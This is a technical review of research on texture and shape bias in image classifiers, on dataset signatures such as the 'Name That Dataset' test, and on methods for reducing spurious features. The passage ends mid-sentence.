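Cue suppression doesn't require images that combine two classes, so it also works for pictures without everyday objects. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical datasets and five collections of satellite and aerial images. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant accuracy on the original images.

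Networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when shuffling disrupted local shape. Most of the medical networks lost a lot of accuracy when colour was removed, except the one for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing had a moderate effect on classifying tissue samples and blood cells but little effect on classifying retina and skin images. In all five satellite collections, smoothing lowered accuracy substantially, and removing colour also had a clear effect. This is plausible because fields and residential areas look more like patterns than single objects, and colour helps distinguish types of land.

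Pretraining on ImageNet shifted the satellite networks somewhat towards shape. In some cases, they lost up to 20% less performance from smoothing or colour removal than networks trained only on satellite images. The overall differences between the fields remained, so a network's preference depends on its task as well as its architecture.

### Showing each cue by itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that the original images are faulty, but test whether a network can recognise each cue alone. They attribute part of the problem to the choice of classes. Cars and boats have distinctive shapes but plain metal surfaces, so their textures reveal little about what they are. In a study of the original images, people identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. If a network rarely chooses a cue that is unrecognisable, it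 doesn't necessarily prefer the other cue.

The REFINED-BIAS benchmark uses ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. The shape images show white contours on a black background. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

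Kim and colleagues let a network rank all of ImageNet's labels and record the rank r of the correct one. The network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r over the N images of that cue:

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

If the correct label ranked first, second, fourth and hundredth on four shape images, the shape sensitivity would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01)/4, or 0.44. The shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. Networks A and B in the invented example could no longer look alike, because their separate sensitivities would differ.

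Using all the labels also avoids a distortion in the original test, which considers only a small set of categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" isn't in the set, the test counts its answer as "cat". This matters little for an ordinary ResNet-50, whose cue-conflict score is 0.22 with the restriction and just under 0.2 without it.

The choice of images and measure changes the ranking of networks much more. The table compares four ResNet-50s that were trained differently. Mixed augmentation blends or partly covers training images and often changes their colours. Stylised training adds images with borrowed textures.

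| Training | Shape preference from cue conflict | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference from REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| One version of mixed augmentation | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Of all the ResNet-50s tested, the last one had the highest shape preference in the cue-conflict test but the lowest shape sensitivity in REFINED-BIAS. The network with mixed augmentation had the highest shape sensitivity, although it scored lower than the ordinary network in the cue-conflict test.

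To validate the benchmark, Kim and colleagues first predicted how five types of training would affect the preference for shape. They expected four to increase it, by disrupting texture or encouraging the use of shape, and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. REFINED-BIAS matched all five expectations, while the original test matched only the one for training with distorted textures. This is useful evidence, but the expectations are assumptions. Adversarial training could make a network ignore fine surface patterns without improving its recognition of outlines, in which case the original test's change in preference and REFINED-BIAS's lack of gain in shape recognition would both be accurate.

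Another possible explanation for the high sensitivities after mixed augmentation is that networks trained on heavily edited pictures cope better with unusual images, such as white contours and rearranged patches. The benchmark's preference measure also compares different classes. It divides a network's success with objects such as hourglasses by its combined success with hourglasses and strawberries, so it does not measure which cue the network would use when both are present. When the researchers added classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected effects mostly disappeared, so the results may be of little use for understanding such classes.

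### Where the two newer tests agree

Both newer tests contradict the idea that an ordinary ResNet-50 has a strong general preference for texture. REFINED-BIAS finds it about equally sensitive to shape and texture, and in cue-suppression tests it depends most on local shape. These results are compatible because REFINED-BIAS measures whether a cue is enough for recognition, while cue suppression measures whether the cue is necessary. For example, a network might recognise a strawberry from its surface alone, but still recognise it by its outline after smoothing has blurred the surface.

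The tests conflict over the effects of training. Kim and colleagues applied Burgert and colleagues' method to their collection of ResNet-50s and found that training designed to encourage the use of shape appeared to increase the preference for texture. They regard this as a failure of cue suppression. The training may instead have taught the networks to recognise shapes in unusual pictures without making them more dependent on shape in ordinary ones.

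### Opposite preferences within one dataset

A single score for a whole dataset can also hide opposite preferences in different classes. The clearest numbers come from Ge and colleagues, who built a network with separate branches for shape, texture and colour. The table gives each branch's share of the total contribution for a dataset of vehicles. The last row averages all ten classes.

| Class | Shape | Texture | Colour |
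|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 44% | 40% | 16% |
| Boat | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Military vehicle | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Pickup truck | 28% | 20% | 53% |
| Average of ten classes | 35% | 31% | 34% |

The average suggests that the network has no preference, but colour contributes more than three times as much for pickup trucks as for cars. Colour works so well for the military vehicles because they are always green in this dataset. In the dataset of birds, colour contributed most overall, and Ge and colleagues found that it made up 99.2% of the total for the Kentucky warbler. But for the American pipit, it made up only 20.4%, while texture made up 72.7%.

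These shares describe a network designed to process the three cues separately, and an ordinary network might use them differently. They also don't show how much accuracy depends on each cue. On 12 ImageNet classes chosen for their distinctive shapes, shape contributed 47%, but removing the shape branch lowered accuracy only from 95% to 86%, because texture and colour carried much of the same information.

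The cues people use also vary by class, even though people almost always choose shape in the cue-conflict test. Ge and colleagues showed 109 participants images reduced to one cue. For classes with distinctive shapes, participants correctly identified 90.0% of images from shape and 49.0% from texture. For classes with distinctive textures, they did slightly better from texture (40.0%) than from shape (33.1%). For classes with distinctive colours, they did best from colour (46.5%).

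The suppression test shows exceptions in an ordinary network too. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the ImageNet classes, but not in the other 120 or so. Its reliance on local shape was unusually low for classes such as zebras, corn, guacamole and spiders' webs, which people might also recognise by their patterns.

### Where texture is the intended evidence

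A tissue sample or a piece of cloth often has no outline that would help to classify it. In such images, people want the network to use texture, so a preference for texture isn't a bias. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied networks for these images and found that the networks relied too heavily on low frequencies, the broad changes in brightness across an image.

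One definition of a low-frequency shortcut sets two conditions. The network must get most of its accuracy from a few low-frequency components, and accuracy must rise when researchers remove such components from both the training and the test images. This definition applies to a whole dataset, whereas the frequency shortcuts for zebras and container ships each concerned a single class.

To test the first condition, the researchers removed one narrow frequency band at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In the texture datasets, a few low bands accounted for most of the drop. This measure probably exaggerates the difference, because fine detail spans many bands and survives the removal of any one.

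The second condition provides better evidence. Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies from the images and trained new networks on what remained. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on the texture datasets, which included tissue samples, textiles and ground surfaces, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. The complete images contain all the information in the filtered ones, so the best possible classifier would do at least as well on the complete images. The gain therefore shows that ordinary training made poor use of the complete images, but it doesn't fully establish why. The researchers attribute it to shading and camera effects that interfere with the network's use of finer detail, but removing differences in brightness may also make training easier in general.

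Artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, lowered the ordinary networks' accuracy by up to 70%. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Blurring, which mainly affects high frequencies, did little harm to the ordinary networks' accuracy, as one would expect if they hardly used fine detail.

This seems to contradict the suppression test, in which smoothing substantially lowered accuracy on satellite images. The datasets and blur strengths differ, so both results may be correct. They suggest that "texture-driven" can describe either the images or the network. The class of a tissue sample may depend on fine texture even if a network classifies it mostly by broad shading. In that case, the appropriate remedy is to make the network rely more on texture, whereas most work on texture bias tries to reduce that reliance.

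### Changing the preference through training

For everyday objects, the simplest remedy is augmentation, which means editing the training images to add variety. Hermann and colleagues added several edits to the training of a ResNet-50 one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. The sketches are human drawings of the ImageNet classes and contain little of the original texture.

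| Training | Shape preference from cue conflict | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.195 | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 0.258 | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 0.307 | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 0.361 | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 0.487 | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Edits applied to more images | 0.552 | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 0.622 | 71.1% | 30.5% |

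The network became better at recognising shapes. By the end of the series, it named the shape's class for 38.3% of conflict images, up from 11.7% at the start. But its shape preference and its accuracy on sketches did not rise together. Distorting the colours produced most of the improvement on sketches but only a small part of the change in preference. The last two steps raised the preference from 0.487 to 0.622 without further improving accuracy on sketches, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.4 percentage points.

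Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on a schedule that imitates the development of human vision from birth to the age of 25. The images are blurred at first, with little contrast or colour, and gradually become sharper and more colourful. Using 1.5 million images from 565 everyday categories, they compared three settings of the schedule with ordinary training, which gave a shape preference of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest setting raised the preference to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger one reached a preference of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest reached 0.90, within the human range of 0.90 to 0.97.

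Contrast had the largest effect. In experiments that separated the changes in blur, contrast and colour, the full schedule gave a preference of 0.85, changing only the contrast gave 0.73, and changing only the blur gave 0.41. Presenting the same levels in random order lowered the preference.

These scores come from the disputed cue-conflict test, so a second test, which uses scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape, is more convincing. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the images, a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images in 14.3%, and one trained with the strongest developmental schedule in 36.2%. The network trained on stylised images still grouped the images mainly by scene, even though such networks have relatively high cue-conflict scores. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise an overall shape.

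### Whether a preference for shape improves generalisation

The cue-conflict test has given contradictory results on whether a preference for shape or for texture goes with higher accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with a stronger preference for texture tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. When they compared different architectures, those with a stronger preference for shape tended to be more accurate. Their own measure gave a more consistent result for ResNet-50s, whose accuracy rose with sensitivity to shape and with sensitivity to texture. A network may therefore benefit from recognising both cues well, whichever one it prefers when they disagree. However, these are correlations, and the ImageNet test images resemble the training images.

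For unfamiliar images, the benefit of relying on shape depends on what has changed. Shape is more useful when a sketch replaces a photograph, because the sketch keeps the outline but loses the texture. Lu and colleagues report that their networks were also more resistant to corrupted images and to small alterations designed to mislead them. But these networks were trained on blurred and low-contrast pictures, so some of this resistance may come from familiarity with degraded images rather than from a preference for shape. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on stylised images improved robustness independently of any preference for shape, and another study in which neither a shape preference nor a texture preference reliably predicted generalisation.

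For skin lesions, they cite a warning that training a network to rely on shape may do harm, because diagnosis depends on a combination of cues. The developmental schedule could have a similar drawback for tissue samples or textiles, since it withholds fine detail early in training, though a network might still learn to use that detail when the schedule restores it later. Lu and colleagues trained on images of everyday objects, so the effect on texture-driven tasks is unknown.

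## Features that identify the dataset an image came from

In its older sense, "dataset bias" concerns the images themselves rather than which cues a network prefers, the subject of the dispute over texture and shape. Because the same websites, photographers or machines supplied all the pictures in a collection, images of every class share some traits, which together form the dataset's signature. For example, one collection's photographs may be darker than another's, whether they show dogs or bridges.

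In the purest case, a trait t is equally common in every class y of a dataset D, but not in every dataset:

P(t | y, D) = P(t | D), and P(t | D) ≠ P(t | D′) for some other dataset D′

Within one dataset, a trait that identifies the dataset carries no information about the label. Many real differences between datasets meet this condition only roughly. For example, a dataset with more street scenes will also contain more cars.

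### Naming the dataset

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) introduced the standard test, a game called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a new image came from. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Some of the collections had very different purposes, so they repeated the test with cropped images of cars from five of them. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. One collection favoured side views, and another favoured racing cars.

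Torralba and Efros also trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others. Average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them, fell from 53.4% on the classifier's own dataset to 27.5% on the others. Signatures may not explain all of this loss, because Torralba and Efros also suspected inconsistent labels and unrepresentative examples of things that are not cars.

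*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) revived the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using much larger collections. Its main test used YFCC (100 million photographs from the website Flickr), CC (12 million captioned web images) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from an archive of web pages). After training on a million images from each, a convolutional network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where chance is 33.3%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

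As a control, Liu and He treated three random samples from YFCC as separate datasets. Networks could memorise the samples if they were small, but their accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Accuracy well above chance on new images therefore requires a real difference between the datasets.

That difference could be trivial, such as the strength of JPEG compression. To test this, Liu and He distorted all the training and test images. Accuracy was still 78.1% with strong blur and 75.1% with strong noise, so they concluded that the networks used more than low-level traces. A network trained to name the source also learned features that helped with recognising objects. A linear classifier using those features recognised 27.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights.

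### Which traits give the source away

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* investigates what distinguishes the same three collections. The researchers reduced every image to one kind of information and trained a new network on the result. With complete images, the reference accuracy was 82.0%, slightly below Liu and He's result because training was shorter.

| What remains of the image | Accuracy |
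|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| High frequencies (fine detail) | 79.2% |
| A copy rebuilt from a compressed version | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Edges where brightness changes sharply | 71.0% |
| Low frequencies (broad changes in brightness) | 70.4% |
| A map of object types | 69.8% |
| A paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
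| The average colour | 48.5% |

A model captioned the images, and a text classifier then predicted each image's source dataset from the caption alone. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and people, DataComp had more products on plain backgrounds, and CC had a mixture of both. The researchers suggest that collection methods partly explain these differences. For example, DataComp's creators kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show single objects.

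These accuracies measure how much each kind of information reveals about the source. They don't show what a network trained on complete images uses, because each figure comes from a new network trained on only the information being tested. The kinds of information also overlap, since adding boxes labeled with object names to the outlines didn't raise accuracy.

### Traces of an image's original size

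Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the accuracy comes from the original size of the images. Among the three collections, images about 100 pixels across came mostly from DataComp, while CC was the most common source at 640 pixels. Engineers usually resize all images to the same dimensions, here 224 by 224 pixels, before giving them to a network. But an enlarged small image looks smoother than a reduced large one, so resizing doesn't remove all evidence of the original size.

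To test whether networks rely on image size, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks computer-generated textures with no objects. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 pixels, three networks assigned between 75% and 83% to DataComp. At 640 pixels, they assigned between 49% and 57% to CC. This is direct evidence that the networks rely on size, although it doesn't show how much size matters when a picture also has recognisable content.

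They also trained networks on two altered versions of the images. For one, they shrank each image to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, to make the traces more alike. For the other, they resized each image to 224 pixels and back to its original size, and kept only the residual, their term for the difference between the result and the original.

| Network | Ordinary images | Resized in two steps | Residuals only |
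|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.21% | 70.91% | 88.46% |
| MViTv2 | 86.53% | 68.36% | 89.37% |
| EfficientViT | 85.01% | 71.64% | 88.87% |

Resizing leaves enough information in the residuals to identify an image's source, but the residuals overstate its role in ordinary images. A picture smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing when it is enlarged and shrunk again, so its residual is nearly blank. A large picture leaves a residual full of edges, which also show some of its content. Two-step resizing removes fine detail as well as traces of size, so the drop of 13 to 18 percentage points can't be attributed entirely to removing those traces.

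Original size could also explain some of the results for reduced images. A picture 100 pixels wide can contain at most 50 alternations of light and dark across its width, and the high-frequency filter removed patterns with fewer than 40. Such a picture would therefore be almost empty after being enlarged and filtered, which would help to identify DataComp. Original size also affects the thickness of the edges, because the researchers traced them before the final resizing. Resizing to 256 pixels thickens a one-pixel edge to about two and a half pixels in a 100-pixel picture, but thins it to about half a pixel in a 500-pixel picture.

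Original image size can't easily explain the caption results, however. A caption might occasionally mention that a picture is blurry, but it contains no pixels, and the text classifier still reached almost twice chance accuracy. Liu and He also reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves little fine detail, and accuracy was still 68.4%. Unless the shrinking left traces of its own, the network must have used something other than original size. The two sets of results are compatible if traces of size raise the accuracy and the collections also differ considerably in content. The traces count as superficial only if the test is supposed to measure those differences in content.

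### Grouping images without dataset names

Saleknia and Sabokrou measure how closely clusters of similar images match the datasets the images came from, without training a network to identify the source. They compute an embedding of each image with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels on 142 million images. They compress each embedding to 20 numbers, keeping similar images close together, and divide the images into as many clusters as there are datasets. They then match each cluster with a different dataset so that as many images as possible fall in their own dataset's cluster, and report the share that do.

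They also report the normalised mutual information between the datasets D and the clusters C:

NMI = 100 · 2·I(D, C) / (H(D) + H(C))

Here, I is the mutual information and H is the entropy. The score is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the datasets and 100 if they match perfectly. It rises slowly at first, so with two datasets and two clusters of equal size, 65% agreement gives a score of only 6.6.

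Agreement was 46.95% for the three collections, with an NMI of 6.60, and 31.47% for five collections, where chance is 20%. The same method recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.80% agreement. Larger versions of DINOv2 improved agreement on CIFAR-10 but not on the three collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the naming test suggests.

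This conclusion assumes that the encoder arranges images mostly by content rather than by how they were processed, and that its training images cover the relevant content. The first assumption is plausible because DINOv2 learned to give similar embeddings to differently cropped and resized versions of a picture, but it holds only partly. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used another network to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images, a linear classifier could tell the new versions from the originals with 76.61% accuracy from the embeddings, although clustering couldn't separate them (50.01% agreement). They acknowledge that DINOv2 may also miss specialised content, and don't recommend the method for medical scans without a suitable encoder.

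They take the result for the enlarged images as evidence that clustering is unaffected by processing and responds to content. But clustering may miss any difference that is small compared with the variety within each dataset. Suppose two collections contain the same mixture of portraits and landscapes, but everyone in one collection wears a hat and no one in the other does. Clustering the images into two groups would probably separate the portraits from the landscapes. The groups would then match the collections no better than chance, even though the hats identify the source of every portrait. A low clustering score therefore doesn't rule out a consistent difference in content.

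The captions suggest that clustering missed some differences in content between the datasets. A linear classifier trained on the DINOv2 embeddings identified an image's source dataset with 66.91% accuracy, and the text classifier was almost as accurate using only the long captions. The true difference in content is probably larger than the clusters suggest but smaller than the classification accuracy suggests.

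Saleknia and Sabokrou also examined the images assigned to their dataset's matching cluster. About 86% of those from CC showed people, clothing or indoor scenes, 84% of those from DataComp looked commercial, and 86% of those from YFCC showed outdoor scenes or vehicles. These themes resemble the ones from the captions, but the percentages describe the clusters more than the datasets, because clustering groups similar images together and the count leaves out images assigned to other clusters.

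### When two hospitals combine their scans

A signature that is harmless within one dataset can become a spurious feature when someone merges datasets. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 scans, and each hospital's type of scanner leaves its own recognisable grain in the image. Hospital A has 500 sick patients and hospital B has 100. Within either hospital, every scan has the same grain, so the grain can't help to identify the sick patients and its bias magnitude is zero.

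In the merged collection, 30% of the patients are sick, but the share is 50% among scans with A's grain and 10% among those with B's. These differences give bias magnitudes of 0.08 and 0.15 nats. Merging the collections created this bias without changing any image or label. If both hospitals had the same disease rate, the magnitudes would have stayed at zero.

Now suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and nothing else in the scans indicates the disease. The table compares a classifier that uses only the shadow with the most accurate classifier for the merged scans.

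| Group | Scans | Shadow only | Shadow and grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 500 | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 500 | 80% | 80% |
| Sick, hospital B | 100 | 80% | 0% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 900 | 80% | 100% |
| All scans | 2,000 | 80% | 85% |

A patient with a shadow has an 80% chance of being sick at hospital A but only a 31% chance at hospital B, where the disease is much rarer. The most accurate classifier therefore relies on the shadow for scans with A's grain and labels all scans with B's grain healthy. It gains five percentage points of accuracy on average but misses every sick patient at hospital B. If hospital A bought a scanner of B's type, the classifier would miss all of A's sick patients too.

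By definition, the shortcut bias of this classifier is zero.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a real case of this kind, the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients only by source, with all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients, gave a 0.861 probability of placing a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

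A pneumonia network trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on combined test scans from both sources, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. This would be expected if the network used a scan's source to predict pneumonia, because the source can't help to rank patients within a single hospital. But the two groups of patients also differed in other ways, such as age, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources. Training with pneumonia rates of 9% in one source and 1% in the other gave a higher score on combined scans from the same sources than training with 5% in both, but it did not improve the score on scans from Indiana.

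Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often merging datasets does harm in *When More is Less*. They trained networks to detect lung and heart conditions in X-rays from one source, then added X-rays from a second. For each pair of sources, they measured accuracy on four groups: patients with and without the condition in each source. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell in 47 of 108 cases, even though the test included patients from the added source. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the source alone and fell for the others, much as it does for hospital B in the table.

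### What the test can show about other models

A high score on the naming test shows that a network can learn to recognise the source, but not that a network trained for another task will use that information. The same is true of the camera traces in pretrained encoders. Compton and colleagues studied networks trained to detect disease in scans from a single source. They found that a linear classifier could use these networks' embeddings to tell any two sources apart almost perfectly, including sources the networks had never seen. The source could not have helped the networks during training, because it was the same for every scan.

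The naming test is also a poor guide to how well a model will work on another dataset. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a network that distinguished four public X-ray collections almost perfectly. They also trained disease classifiers on each collection and tested them on the others, using the same kind of ranking score as Zech and colleagues. On scans from the Spanish collection PadChest, a ResNet-50 scored 0.941 when trained on PadChest, 0.882 when trained on the NIH's scans and 0.590 when trained on Stanford's. A deeper ResNet trained on Stanford's scans scored 0.880. All four collections were almost perfectly recognisable, so recognisability can't explain why some classifiers' scores fell so much more than others'. Differences in how each collection's creators assigned labels may also have contributed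 to these drops.

Testing whether a model can name the dataset an image came from can show which collections need a direct test of reliance on dataset-specific features, especially if their disease rates differ. It can't replace the direct test, such as changing the grain of a scan and comparing the diagnoses.

A low score doesn't guarantee quality either, because the test only compares collections with each other. If two collections contained only daylight photos, a network might be unable to tell them apart, and a model trained on both could still fail on photos taken at night.

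## Reducing the biases, one or several at a time

Most methods for reducing bias target features that correlate with the label. They differ in what engineers need to know beforehand and in whether they change the training data, the training procedure or the trained network. Each method is also based on a particular definition of bias, which limits the kinds of bias it can reduce.

### Giving more weight to small groups

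If engineers know the background of every training photograph, they can give more weight to the groups in which background and label disagree. They can fix these weights before training, as when each waterbird on land counts 18 times in the thousand photographs. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for neural networks in 2020, adjusts the weights during training instead. As Delzer and Bender describe in their 2026 reproducibility study, the method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. Each training step then reduces the weighted sum of the group losses.

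This method can fail when a large network memorises the 50 waterbirds on land. The network's loss on them falls to almost zero, so the method stops giving them extra weight, but the network still uses the background to classify new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early and penalised large parameters. They also added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. If C is 1, this adds 0.14 for a group of 50 images and 0.03 for a group of 850, so small groups keep some priority even when the network fits them perfectly.

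Group DRO treats bias as a difference in performance between known groups. It can't protect a group that nobody has labelled, and it may spend its effort on birds that are simply hard to recognise. (The penalty on unequal losses between classes, from the work on medical diagnosis, has the same weakness.)

### Training against a biased helper

Nam and colleagues, who showed with coloured digits that networks prefer features that are easy to learn, used this preference to do without background labels. Their method, Learning from Failure, trains a helper network to follow the easy feature and a main network to do better where the helper fails. Kuang and colleagues give the weight that this method and many later ones assign to an image:

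weight = helper's loss / (main network's loss + helper's loss)

Suppose that, for a picture of a waterbird on land, the helper gives the correct label a probability of 10% and the main network gives it 50%. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so the picture's weight is 2.30 / (2.30 + 0.69) = 0.77. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 99% and 80%, the weight is 0.04. The main network therefore learns mostly from pictures with misleading backgrounds.

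Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, is simpler. It trains one network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

Both methods assume that a network learns the biased feature first. An image can also have a high loss because it is mislabelled or the bird is partly hidden, and the helper can't distinguish these images from ones with a misleading background.

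### When few images carry a biased feature

Kuang and colleagues found that helper methods depend on benchmarks in which almost every image has a biased feature. The helper can reduce its loss on most of these images by learning that feature. If most images are bias-neutral, it has to learn the object itself to do well on them. Its loss on these images then falls, so they get little weight in the main network's training, even though they could be the most useful for learning to recognise the object.

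Debias in Destruction damages the object in the helper's training images. For photographs, it shuffles patches to disrupt shape. The helper can still learn colours but can no longer recognise most objects, so its loss on neutral images stays high and these images keep their weight. The main network trains on intact images.

The table shows results for coloured digits. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy on bias-conflicting images and the second is the accuracy on a balanced test set. The last row has only one number because no colour was biased.

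| Training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | The same with Debias in Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation in most images | 48.5% / 53.4% | 65.6% / 64.6% | 66.9% / 68.0% |
| Strong correlation in few images | 85.2% / 89.8% | 58.0% / 63.3% | 90.6% / 89.1% |
| Weak correlation | 91.1% / 91.7% | 68.4% / 69.7% | 91.0% / 91.1% |
| No correlation | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

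Kuang and colleagues emphasise the large improvement over the original helper methods. Compared with ordinary training, however, Debias in Destruction mostly recovers accuracy that the helper method had lost. The exception is the second row, where accuracy on conflicting images rose by 5.4 percentage points. For pictures with artificial corruptions, the same combination was slightly worse than ordinary training when few images were biased. On Waterbirds, only one of four helper methods beat ordinary training, even with Debias in Destruction added.

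The results for celebrity portraits are better. Adding Debias in Destruction to Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6% and average accuracy from 80.5% to 86.9%. Worst-group accuracy was 45.6% with ordinary training and 91.5% with Group DRO, which needs group labels.

Shuffling patches works best when shape is the intended evidence and the bias lies in colour. Fur texture partly survives the shuffling, so a helper could learn to identify cats by it. The method would then discourage the main network from using a real feature of cats. For tissue samples, where texture is the intended evidence, engineers would need to damage the images in some other way.

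### Correcting a finished network

Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, changes only the last layer of a trained network. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to detect the bird, and that the last layer gives too much weight to the background. Engineers collect a small set with the same number of images from every group and retrain the last layer on it. Moayeri and colleagues apply the same idea without group labels by retraining on low-spuriosity images.

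Other methods treat the bias as a direction in the network's internal values. One of them, P-ClArC, compares images of a single class with and without a feature, such as a watermark, and finds the direction v in which their internal values differ. If v has length 1, the method replaces an image's values a with

a − (v · (a − z)) v

where z is the average for images without the watermark. All images then have the same value along v, so the later layers can't use it to distinguish between them. But the correction applies to every class. Removing mountains to help with the Alpine ibex would also remove them from pictures of volcanoes. SpuFix avoids this by correcting the score of one class at a time. A relative of P-ClArC called RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how strongly its scores respond to small changes along v, and engineers can limit the penalty to chosen classes.

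Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels. An image generator edits each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the object itself has changed. If the prediction switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the generator darkened a watermark but left the mouth the same, the edited picture is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". This can work even if the original data contain no unsmiling faces with a dark watermark.

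### A comparison on small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared these methods with little data. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with just eight and two of these in the smallest group. They trained one ResNet-18 per dataset in the ordinary way and applied each correction to that same network. They gave correct group labels to the methods that need them. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies. The last row also includes four datasets with a less symmetric correlation.

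| Task and superficial feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; the hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
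| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets, but it also had more help than the other methods. Its teacher was another network, rather than a person, trained on the same task using data with equal groups. The result shows what CFKD can do with an almost ideal teacher. Bender is also one of the method's developers.

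These conditions put DFR at a particular disadvantage. It usually had only 32 images for retraining, and the network had already memorised most of them, so retraining could do little to reduce the loss. It came second on the follicles, where it had 372 images. Its developers recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare.

The smallest group has two validation images, so accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Choosing settings by that accuracy is partly luck, which makes small differences in the table hard to interpret.

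Correct group labels are also rare in practice. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them by clustering attribution maps, and obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In the tissue images, the clusters reflected a black bar on a few pictures instead of the colour cast. For the follicles, replacing the correct labels with the clustered ones lowered RR-ClArC's result from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the result with no correction.

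### Suppressing concepts found through mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* proposes a way to find and remove biased concepts without group labels or retraining. The method requires labelled images, including some that the network misclassifies. For each class, it cuts the images that the network assigned to that class into patches and breaks down the network's response to the patches into about ten concepts, such as "open water" or "feathers".

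It then takes the misclassified images and calculates how the internal values would have to change to improve the answer. If the network missed a waterbird on land, the calculation tends to add water. If it mistook a landbird on water for a waterbird, the calculation tends to remove water. A concept's bias score is

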